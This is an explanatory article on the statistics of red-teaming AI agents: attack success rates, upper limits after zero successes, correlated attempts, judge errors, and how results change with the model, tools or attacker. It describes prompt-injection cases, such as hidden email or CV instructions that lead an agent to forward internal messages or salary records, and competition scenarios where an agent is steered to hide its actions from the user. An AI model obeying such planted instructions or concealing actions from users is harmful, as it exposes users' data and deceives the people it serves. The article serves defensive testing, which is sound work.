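# Repeated security testing of AI systems: what a passed test shows after the model, tools, users or documents change

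## Security tests of AI systems and the changes that follow them

In a security test of an AI system, people or programs attack the system under controlled conditions to find out whether a real attacker could make it do something its owner forbids. Practitioners also call this red teaming. Most of the systems they attack are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Many are agents, meaning the model can also call tools, which are other programs that search files, open web pages, run code or send email.

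Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Testers therefore attack the whole deployed system, not just the model. The system keeps changing after they finish, sometimes within days.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and leaks between users

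Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of the user. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in its September 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent also reads the hidden instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker needs no account on the system and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

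In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces prompt injection to the way language models handle text. In SQL injection, a much older attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely by passing the visitor's entry to the database through a separate channel, where it is never executed as a command. A language model has no such channel. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the attacker's email as one sequence of text and predicts what follows. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection can be, and that designers should plan for the remaining risk. If so, testers can measure how hard the attack is but can hardly confirm that the flaw is gone.

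A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places jailbreaks among the attacks that a system's primary user makes by typing into it. It separates them from indirect prompt injection, in which someone tampers with documents or web pages that the system will later read. Usage varies, however, as NIST also recognises a "direct" prompt injection, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a type of prompt injection, or its goal. The practical difference for a tester is that a jailbreaker has to be able to type into the system, whereas someone planting an indirect injection only has to get the system to read a document.

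A leak between users can happen without any hostile text, and training the model to resist hostile instructions does not prevent this kind of leak. For example, an employee asks an ordinary question, the search component returns a file that the employee has no right to open, and the model summarises it. Natanzi and Tang note that this can happen even when the underlying model is safe, and that memory shared between users can cause a similar breach.

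### The parts of a test

Test reports use different terms, but nearly all of them describe an attacker, a target configuration, a set of scenarios, a number of attempts, a judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, and a budget. A test that the security company Gray Swan ran for Anthropic's September card has all six.

Gray Swan trained Shade, an automated attack tool, on the test's own scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones. The target was Claude Fable 5.1 as a coding agent with "thinking" switched on, which means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Shade could make up to 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this set-up deliberately permissive, since a real attacker knows less about the target deployment and risks detection with every failed attempt.

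A scenario is a test situation with a fixed task, environment and attacker goal, and an attempt is one try by the attacker to reach that goal. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) presents a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for agent security. Each scenario specifies a role and task for the defending system, a place where the attacker can insert text, and a success criterion that a program can check.

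That criterion is the judge, and it is easiest to apply when the attacker's goal leaves a trace. AgentDojo, a benchmark used by several research groups, pairs a legitimate user task with an attacker's task in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models and judged each case from the final state of the environment and the log of tool calls, which show, for example, whether money was transferred. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that some benchmarks add a language model as judge for vaguer goals. Such a judge can be wrong, so a count of zero successes is only as reliable as the judge's ability to recognise a success.

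Results are usually summarized as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The choice matters because the two can differ widely. In the same runs of the coding test, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The share of scenarios is higher because an attacker who keeps trying needs only one success in each.

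For the same reason a scenario-level rate means little without its budget. In another test in Anthropic's card, with attacks from public red-teaming competitions, the chance of finding a successful attack on Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Researchers have built the budget into their measures:

- *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) counts a scenario as resisting *k* attempts only if none of the first *k* succeeds, so the share of resisting scenarios can fall as *k* grows but never rise.
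- *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts the share of test cases in which at least one of *N* separate attempts succeeds.
- *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of agents that use web browsers, allows up to 64 attempts per task and stops at the first success. Its figures are therefore rates over tasks, and nobody should compare them with a rate over attempts.

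*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also measures utility, or how often the agent completes the user's legitimate task, with and without an attack. Security results should include this figure, because an agent that refuses all work would pass every security test.

### What a result belongs to

A configuration is everything that determines the tested system's behaviour: the model version and its settings, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's words), the tools, the permissions, the safeguards and the document sources. A safeguard is a protection added around the model, such as a classifier that blocks requests or checks tool outputs. A test result applies to the configuration tested, which a product's name does not reliably identify. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*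 (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

Calling the coding test a test of "Fable 5.1" was close to misleading, because the outcome depended mostly on an older model and on safeguards. When one of Fable 5.1's safeguards blocks a request, the system can have the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of the attacks in those succeeded. When the testers switched on a further safeguard, which inspects tool results for injected instructions, Shade's success rate fell from 9.26% to 2.05% of attempts.

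Testers can also get the configuration wrong without noticing. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking. Anthropic had changed the default for its latest models so that thinking was on unless a developer explicitly set the option, and the test runs had left it unset. In the corrected tests of agents that operate a computer's screen, Shade's attacks against Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without it.

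### Why a list of changes does not predict behaviour

In ordinary software, an engineer can use a list of code changes to help judge which old test results still hold. The engineer can trace which parts of the program use the altered function, rerun the tests that cover them, and be fairly confident that the other results still hold. Even in ordinary software, this method can miss problems because distant parts of a program sometimes interact unexpectedly, but it reduces the number of tests to rerun.

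Moving to a new version of a language model may take one changed line of code, the line with the model's name. But billions of numbers inside the model have changed, and nobody can tell from them how the system will respond to a particular email. The model's developers are in much the same position as their customers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* refers readers elsewhere for changes to the programming interface. For changes in behaviour, it tells them to start from what they observe, such as a turn that ends before the work is done or a coding agent that repeats existing code instead of merging it. Even an unchanged system prompt can work differently after an upgrade, so the guide also covers instructions that customers wrote for earlier models.

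Some parts of an AI system are ordinary code. If a fixed rule blocks all email to addresses outside the company, an engineer can read the rule and see that a new model version leaves it in place. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) treats classical software tests as necessary but not sufficient for agents. It argues that many failures arise from how the planner, memory, tools and users interact, and that an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory and workflows change and updates are made.

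The same input can also give different outputs. At each step a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that repeated runs of one test may therefore involve different tool calls or reasoning and end in different answers, whereas traditional testing relies on a fixed input giving a fixed output. The longer the task, the more likely it is that something will differ. If an agent takes 50 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of repeating its earlier result, the chance that the whole run repeats is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. Testers can set the randomness to zero, as in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, but users may well run the live product with it on. One failed attack is therefore weak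 evidence that the same attack will fail later, so testers make many attempts in each scenario.

### A test in March and a system in September

In an invented example, a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can search its HR and finance files and send email. Each user has the role of employee, manager or contractor. In March, testers attacked the assistant with prompt injection in 50 scenarios, making 20 attempts in each. In one scenario, a job applicant's CV in the HR files contained hidden instructions to email salary records to an outside address. None of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, and the company put the assistant into service.

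Between March and September four kinds of change can alter that outcome:

- A new model version can respond differently to the very texts that failed in March, even if the company touches nothing else.
- A new integration, such as a link to a calendar or a chat service, can give attackers another place to plant text and the assistant another way to send data out.
- A different user role changes which files the assistant may open and what it may do, so an attack that found nothing worth stealing in a contractor's session may reach the payroll in a manager's.
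- A changed set of source documents can bring in hostile text of a kind the testers never tried, or put a confidential file where an ordinary search will find it.

The model, tools, users and documents can all change within six months. New CVs and invoices arrive every working day. Model versions also change often: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 had followed by early November. Attackers also learn new methods, even if the company changes nothing.

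The company wanted the March test to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, based on stated evidence, that a system has a stated security property. The property might be that someone who can only place text in the company's files cannot get the assistant to send HR or finance data to an outsider. The evidence was 1,000 failed attempts against one configuration. This evidence was limited even in March, because 1,000 attempts can easily miss an attack that works once in several thousand tries. By September, the assistant may have the same name but almost none of the components the testers attacked. The company cannot repeat the whole test every time someone files a document, so it needs to know how much of its confidence from March is still justified and which changes have undermined the rest.

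## What a test with no successful attacks proves

In March the company's testers attempted 1,000 attacks, and none succeeded. The company needs to know how much it could conclude from the test at the time before it asks which conclusions still held in September.

### The upper limit after zero successes

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 1%, 1,000 attempts would all fail only about four times in 100,000, so a clean result practically excludes a rate that high. At 0.1% they would all fail 37% of the time, and a clean result is poor evidence against such a rate. By convention, testers exclude every rate at which a clean result would have had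 a probability below 5%. The highest rate they cannot exclude satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For the company's 1,000 attempts, the limit is 0.299%. The rule of three approximates it as 3/*n*, or 0.3% here. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and it is accurate enough once *n* exceeds about 30.

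The "95% confidence" describes the method, so a tester who calculates such limits over a whole career will set them too low in at most 5% of cases. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular assistant's attack success rate is below 0.3%. A more cautious tester can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the limit to 0.46%.

Carter and Woolson also use the formula to work out how many patients a trial needs. Up to 31% of patients given initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin are expected to suffer irreversible hearing loss. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. By the same calculation, the company would need 2,995 attempts with no successful attack to lower its own limit to 0.1% at 95% confidence. Each further tenfold reduction requires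 about ten times as many attempts.

A limit of 0.3% still leaves room for successful attacks by email. If the true rate equals that limit, an attacker who writes to 1,000 inboxes can expect three successes and has a 95% chance of at least one, which follows from how the limit is defined. The chance is smaller if the true rate is lower, but a tester who initially considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should still put the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts at about 50%.

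### One thousand attempts or fifty scenarios

The company's attempts were not independent. All 20 attempts in the CV scenario, for example, shared a task, a file and an attacker goal. If the assistant reliably ignores instructions in CVs, the second failed attack adds little information and the twentieth adds almost none. In the extreme case, where all 20 attempts in a scenario always end the same way, the company has effectively made only 50 observations, one per scenario. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%.

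The two limits also measure different things. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation, released in February 2026, distinguishes a system's performance on a benchmark's fixed items from its performance across the wider population of similar items. The 0.3% limit applies to the fixed items, here the average success rate in these 50 scenarios if testers kept making the same sort of attempts, provided that repeated attempts within a scenario are independent. The 5.8% limit applies to the wider population, as the share of all such scenarios in which 20 attempts would produce at least one success.

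Neither figure is a limit for the CV scenario alone, where twenty failed attacks give an upper limit of 13.9% on the success rate. An attack that steals the payroll one time in eight could therefore have gone unnoticed.

The wider population is partly hypothetical. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) asks the reader to imagine that a test's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen collection. The company's testers instead wrote 50 scenarios that occurred to them, and nobody has a list of all the ways hostile text might reach the assistant to sample from. The 5.8% limit therefore applies to scenarios these testers might equally well have written, and it may not hold for a kind of attack that would never have occurred to them.

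Most real tests fall somewhere between fully independent attempts and identical ones. Statisticians describe the position with a design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate. With *m* attempts in each scenario and a correlation *r* between their outcomes, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives a rough count of the independent attempts to which they are equivalent. For the company's test the results would be:

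| Correlation within a scenario | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper limit on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 5.8% |

Miller measured the effect of grouping questions in ordinary capability tests of Anthropic's models. In DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) was 3.05 times as large once Miller allowed for the grouping. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9, so 1,000 DROP questions provide roughly as much information as 107 independent ones. The ratio was only 1.10 in RACE-H, a reading test that also groups questions by passage, so a tester cannot guess the correlation from the layout of the test.

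A test with no successful attacks also gives no way to estimate this correlation. Because the outcomes don't vary, both the ordinary standard error and Miller's corrected version are zero, which taken literally would mean a success rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of its examples is a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. The exact limit avoids the false zero, but the company still has to use a correlation from another test or report both ends of the range.

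The company can also include more scenarios in its next test. Miller shows that repeating a question reduces only the uncertainty from random variation in the answers, not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the company can run 1,000 more attempts, it will usually learn more about the wider population of scenarios by testing new ones than by making another 20 attempts at each old one. But with only one or two attempts per scenario, it will learn little about an attacker who keeps trying.

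### Two results for Claude Fable 5.1

In Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1 as a browser agent, all 1,100 injection attempts failed. The testers made ten attempts in each of 110 environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. The attacks came from earlier testing against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Each environment ensured that the agent would encounter the attack, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. The testers switched on "auto mode", which combines inspection of tool results with a classifier that can block the agent's tool calls.

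If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.27%. If each of the 110 environments counts as one observation instead, the limit is 2.7%, and it applies to the share of such environments in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

Anthropic ran the same test without the safeguards, which gives some evidence about the correlation. Attackers succeeded in 29 of 100 attempts in ten of the environments, and in none of the 1,000 attempts in the other hundred. Even if the 29 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the ten environments, the design effect would be about 2.7. If outcomes with auto mode on are correlated to the same degree, the 1,100 attempts are equivalent to about 400 independent ones, and the limit is around 0.7%. The correlation may differ, however, because auto mode could leave a different set of environments vulnerable.

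Claude Fable 5, the previous version, had one success in the same test with auto mode on, which raises the limit from 2.7% of environments to 4.2%. Both limits apply to attacks that people had developed against Opus 4.7, and nobody in this test rewrote an attack after watching auto mode block it.

The second result comes from agents that operate a computer through its screen. Shade, the automated attack tool from the earlier coding test, made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario. The formula for zero successes no longer applies, but by the same reasoning the tester finds the success rate at which two or fewer successes would have a probability of 5%. That rate is 0.22% if the attempts are treated as independent, and 39% if the tester counts scenarios instead, with two successes out of 14.

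Both limits come from the same runs. The lower limit is relevant to an attacker who gets one try at a randomly chosen task, and the higher limit to an attacker who can try 200 times. Someone who read only the headline rate of 0.07% would not know that Shade broke one scenario in seven, or that the true share could be much higher because so few scenarios were tested.

The results for Claude Opus 5 show how badly the assumption of independence can fail in this test. Shade's five successes against it were all in the same scenario. If successes fell on the 14 scenarios at random, all five would fall on the same one about once in 38,000 times.

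### Why repeated attempts do not simply add up

If an attacker makes *k* independent attempts, each with the same success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If attempts really were independent and equally likely to succeed, a tester could measure *p* once and calculate this chance for any number of attempts.

In published results, repeated attacks succeed less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula then predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the reported figures were 33.6% and 63%. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 as a computer-use agent without safeguards. The formula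 predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts, but the reported figure was 78.6%. The gaps are smaller in Anthropic's September results, which cover fewer attempts and use attacks from public competitions.

| Model and test | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
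| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, competition attacks | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The most likely explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that, for Opus 4.5, each attempt works 7.5% of the time in 63% of scenarios and never works in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7% over all scenarios. With ten attempts, the attacker breaks 54% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 34% of the total. With 100 attempts, the attacker breaks practically all the vulnerable scenarios, and the total levels off at 63%. This crude two-group model matches all three reported figures to within a percentage point. The formula was wrong because it treated every scenario as if it had the average success rate. In reality, the attacker breaks the easy scenarios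 early and uses the remaining attempts on the hard ones.

But three points on a curve cannot show that the hard scenarios are safe. If attacks on them succeeded once in 10,000 attempts instead of never, the share of scenarios broken within 100 attempts would rise by less than half a percentage point. With 10,000 attempts, the attacker would break about 86% of all scenarios instead of 63%. The flattening of the curve is therefore reassuring only if defenders can stop an attacker from making that many attempts.

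When the probability of success differs between attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the product of each attempt's probability of failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this formula to calculate the risk over a whole deployment. They found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to work, because many small probabilities accumulate. A tester using the formula needs a success rate for each scenario, not just an average. The formula also doesn't account for learning, so an attacker who improves after each failure can do better than any calculation from the early attempts suggests.

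### Estimating what the testers did not find

A failed attack still provides information because it shows how the assistant responded. Researchers who work on fuzzing have found a way to use this kind of information. Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and checks for crashes. Someone whose fuzzer has run for a week without a crash is in much the same position as the company in March.

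*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to software testing. An ecologist who samples insects in a rain forest never catches every species, but the rare ones in the sample help estimate how many are missing. If many species have turned up exactly once, the next insect may well belong to a new one. The Good-Turing estimate of that probability is the number of species seen once divided by the size of the sample. In software testing, each generated input is an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program's code. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug also does something new, so the probability of something new is an upper limit on the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input reveals a bug when none has appeared so far.

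The company could try the same with its 1,000 attempts by sorting them by the sequence of tool calls the assistant made. If 12 sequences occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next attempt produces an unseen sequence is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. That is higher than 0.3%, but testers can use it to judge whether the assistant is still behaving in ways they haven't seen. The sorting has to be fine enough to separate attacks from normal work. If the assistant often reads an HR file and then sends an email in normal work, an attack that changes only the recipient's address would look like a familiar sequence, and the estimate would no longer put an upper limit on the risk.

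Even in fuzzing, the Good-Turing estimate can be far off. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which one rarely used branch leads to about a thousand further pieces of code. When the hundredth input enters that branch, the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece, which gives 3 out of 100. On eight real programs, their method had a median error one-fifth as large as Good-Turing's. Overestimates like this are at least on the safe side, because they make the tester continue longer than necessary.

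Adaptive testing can produce the opposite error. Many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations of them, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators built for random inputs substantially understate the risk in these runs. An engineer who trusts them might stop testing when the run needs to be orders of magnitude longer. Lee and Böhme later tested one estimator meant for adaptive fuzzers, and its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs. An attack tool that adapts to an agent's replies similarly changes its chance of success during the test, so the company should be wary of applying these estimators to its results.

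Another ecological method estimates the number of undiscovered attacks. Two teams test separately, and the overlap between their findings indicates how much both have missed. If one team finds 20 attacks, the other finds 15, and ten are the same, the estimated total is 30, which means both teams missed about five. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this method for fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and because the two searches are not statistically independent. Both problems look worse with prompt injection, because there is no agreed rule for deciding whether a reworded email is a new attack, and two red teams may well have read the same articles about what works.

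Jones and colleagues instead use the probability that each prompt will work, since a prompt that fails once may still succeed on another try. They measure this probability for every prompt in a test set and take the ten highest values. After a suitable transformation, these values fall roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They extend the line to forecast how effective the best prompt will be in a larger set, for example among 90,000 prompts when only 900 have been measured.

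The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When risk was measured on 900 prompts and forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, forecasts for the most effective prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for judging whether a failure is likely to appear in a much larger deployment, though a tenfold error can be the difference between a tolerable risk and an intolerable one.

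The forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They also need prompts with a measured probability of success above zero, because a zero cannot be placed on the line that the forecast extends. The company has only a log of 1,000 failed attacks. When Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities by sampling answers, they drew 100 answers per prompt, and 500 for substances where too few prompts had worked. In most of their experiments they avoided this sampling by reading the probabilities the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. An attack on an agent may take many steps and tool calls, and it has no single answer whose probability can be read.

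### Mistakes by the judge

All these calculations assume that the count of successes is correct. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events when a trial reports none. A security tester should likewise ask how thoroughly the judge checked for successful attacks.

If the judge detects only a fraction *s* of real successes, the upper limit must be divided by *s*. If it detects 80%, for example, the company's upper limits rise from 0.3% to 0.37% and from 5.8% to about 7.3%. The company can estimate *s* by giving the judge recordings of known successful attacks. If the judge detects all 30 of 30, it may still miss up to 9.5% of successes of that kind, by the same zero-event formula.

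Dividing by *s* does not correct for types of successful attack that the judge cannot detect. Suppose the judge in the CV scenario searches outgoing emails for salary figures. It would catch every email with the figures in plain text and miss every email in which the attacker had told the assistant to encode them. People could read some of the failed runs as a check, but if they read 100 of the 1,000 runs at random and found no overlooked success, there could still be almost 30 among the rest. It would be better to pick out runs in which the assistant did something unusual, such as sending an email when the task did not call for one.

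False alarms matter more when the number of reported successes is small but not zero. A judge that wrongly reports a success once in 1,000 runs would produce about three false alarms in 2,800 runs, more than the two successes reported for Shade in the computer-use test. Testers can catch these errors by reading every reported success, as Anthropic did for the browser test, but this won't reveal successes that the judge failed to report.

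### Random samples and attackers who choose

The limits in this section assume that future attempts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A drug trial meets that condition reasonably well, because nobody directs side effects at the most vulnerable patients. Attackers, however, look for the weakest point and keep using it once they find it.

If one email wording in a million works against the assistant every time and all others fail, a test with 1,000 random wordings would miss it 99.9% of the time. The tester would then report a limit of 0.3%, which is correct because the average success rate is 0.0001%. But an attacker who had found the wording would succeed in every inbox. Similarly, a limit of 5.8% across scenarios leaves room for one kind of document in 20 to be vulnerable, and an attacker who can choose the document will choose that kind.

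Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search for failures can find cases too rare to occur in practice. Rarity is a fair reason to discount accidental failures but a poor one when someone is attacking the system, because a rare wording stops being rare once people can copy it.

The company can still use its March figures if it states which attackers they cover. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its estimate of residual risk in fuzzing to an attacker who has similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. The company could similarly say that attackers using the testers' methods, with about the same effort, succeed in less than 0.3% of attempts in these 50 scenarios, provided that the attempts are independent and the judge is sound. That figure doesn't cover better attackers, who can succeed far more often. After Gray Swan trained Shade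 for longer and on more varied attacks, Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 was several times higher in the same 40 coding scenarios.

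## How the result depends on the attacker

In September 2026, Anthropic published two results for Claude Opus 5 from the same 40 coding scenarios, both with thinking switched on. One version of the attack tool Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 90.93%. Both figures can be right because an attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the system, and Gray Swan had changed the attacker.

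### Two versions of Shade

Shade combines automated search, ideas from human testers, and reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error and rewards each success. Both versions of Shade practised on the test's own scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, but the newer one trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. For these runs, the testers switched off the safeguard that inspects tool results.

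| Model | Older Shade | Newer Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, with thinking | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5, with thinking | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5, without thinking | 3.61% (29 of 40) | 84.94% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) |
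| Claude Sonnet 5, without thinking | 0.15% (4 of 40) | 40.30% (40 of 40) |

The older Shade broke 27 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with thinking, but averaged only about eight successes per 200 attempts in those 27. The newer Shade averaged 182 successes per 200 attempts across all 40. A defender who hoped to notice an attacker after a few dozen failures would have had some chance against the older tool but almost none against the newer one.

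The ranking of the models also changed. Against the older Shade, Opus 5 with thinking looked less than a third as vulnerable as either Fable model, but against the newer one it was the most vulnerable of all. Thinking seemed to make Sonnet 5 slightly worse against the older tool, though this rests on about 24 successes against 12. Against the newer tool, thinking halved the attack success rate. A company choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 would have picked Opus 5 based on the older figures and Fable 5.1 based on the newer ones.

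Some of Opus 5's high rate may come from attacks tailored to it. Anthropic does not name the models on which Gray Swan trained the newer version, but Opus 5 came out in July, so it could have been among them.

The result also depends on the system. Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 reported a rate of 0.56% with thinking, in the same number of scenarios and apparently with the same older Shade. The rise to 2.68% probably came mostly from fallbacks to an older model, which the September tests included for the first time. Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, stayed at about 0.3% and seven scenarios. The rate for Opus 5 rose about fivefold when the system changed but the attacker apparently didn't, then 34-fold when only the attacker changed.

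Anthropic will use the newer test as its main coding benchmark from now on, but treats it as a stress test rather than a forecast of real attacks, because real attackers know less about the target and they risk being detected. It calls the older test permissive for the same reasons.

These reasons are stronger for some products than for others. Anyone can install a public coding agent and practise attacks on their own copy, where a failed attack need not alert the eventual victim. The company's assistant is harder to copy, because an outsider doesn't know its system prompt, tools or files. Shade had also practised on the same scenarios that Gray Swan then used to test it, so the 90.93% result doesn't show how well it would do on an unfamiliar task.

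### The competition behind a benchmark

Opus 5 also has two scores on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. In July 2026 the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.0%, and in September it was 4.8%. The benchmark is a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks that people wrote in public competitions and that testers replay unchanged against each system.

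*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition that the benchmark builds on. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with various tools, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved agents that operate a screen.

In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a code file, and tried to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. Usually, the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened from the user. In one scenario, for example, the participant had to get an assistant that was looking for urgent emails to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack had to pass both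 a program that checked for the harmful action and a language model that scored the final answer for concealment and similar criteria.

After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. Success rates against individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. The judges saw only the 67,634 attempts that participants chose to submit, so an attack that worked without the participant noticing would count as unsuccessful.

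Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers often know neither, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks of this kind. The researchers also turned off the filters that some vendors place around their models.

But the rates depended on who took part and for how long. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models, successes became more frequent somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a strategy that had worked. A tester who stopped at 4,000 attempts would have reported a lower rate for the same model.

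The result from a static set also depends on which attacks its makers select. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. In the rerun, 45% of them worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% in the competition, because every attack on the list had already worked against some model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Almost none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, the most susceptible model in the rerun, worked on Opus 4.5, so a set collected only from Qwen3 VL 235B would have made Opus 4.5 look almost invulnerable.

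An attack that had broken a model did not always work again on the same model. The organisers judged each attack once per model and recommend several runs for a more stable result.

Gray Swan holds new competitions regularly and updates the benchmark from them. Several things changed between Opus 5's two scores:

- The benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.
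- In July the Claude models ran without additional safeguards. In September their standard blocking classifiers were on, so an older model answered some of the requests.
- Anthropic stopped reporting scores for models that had been targets in the competitions, since participants tailor their attacks to the model in front of them. Dropping those models made more of the attacks usable.

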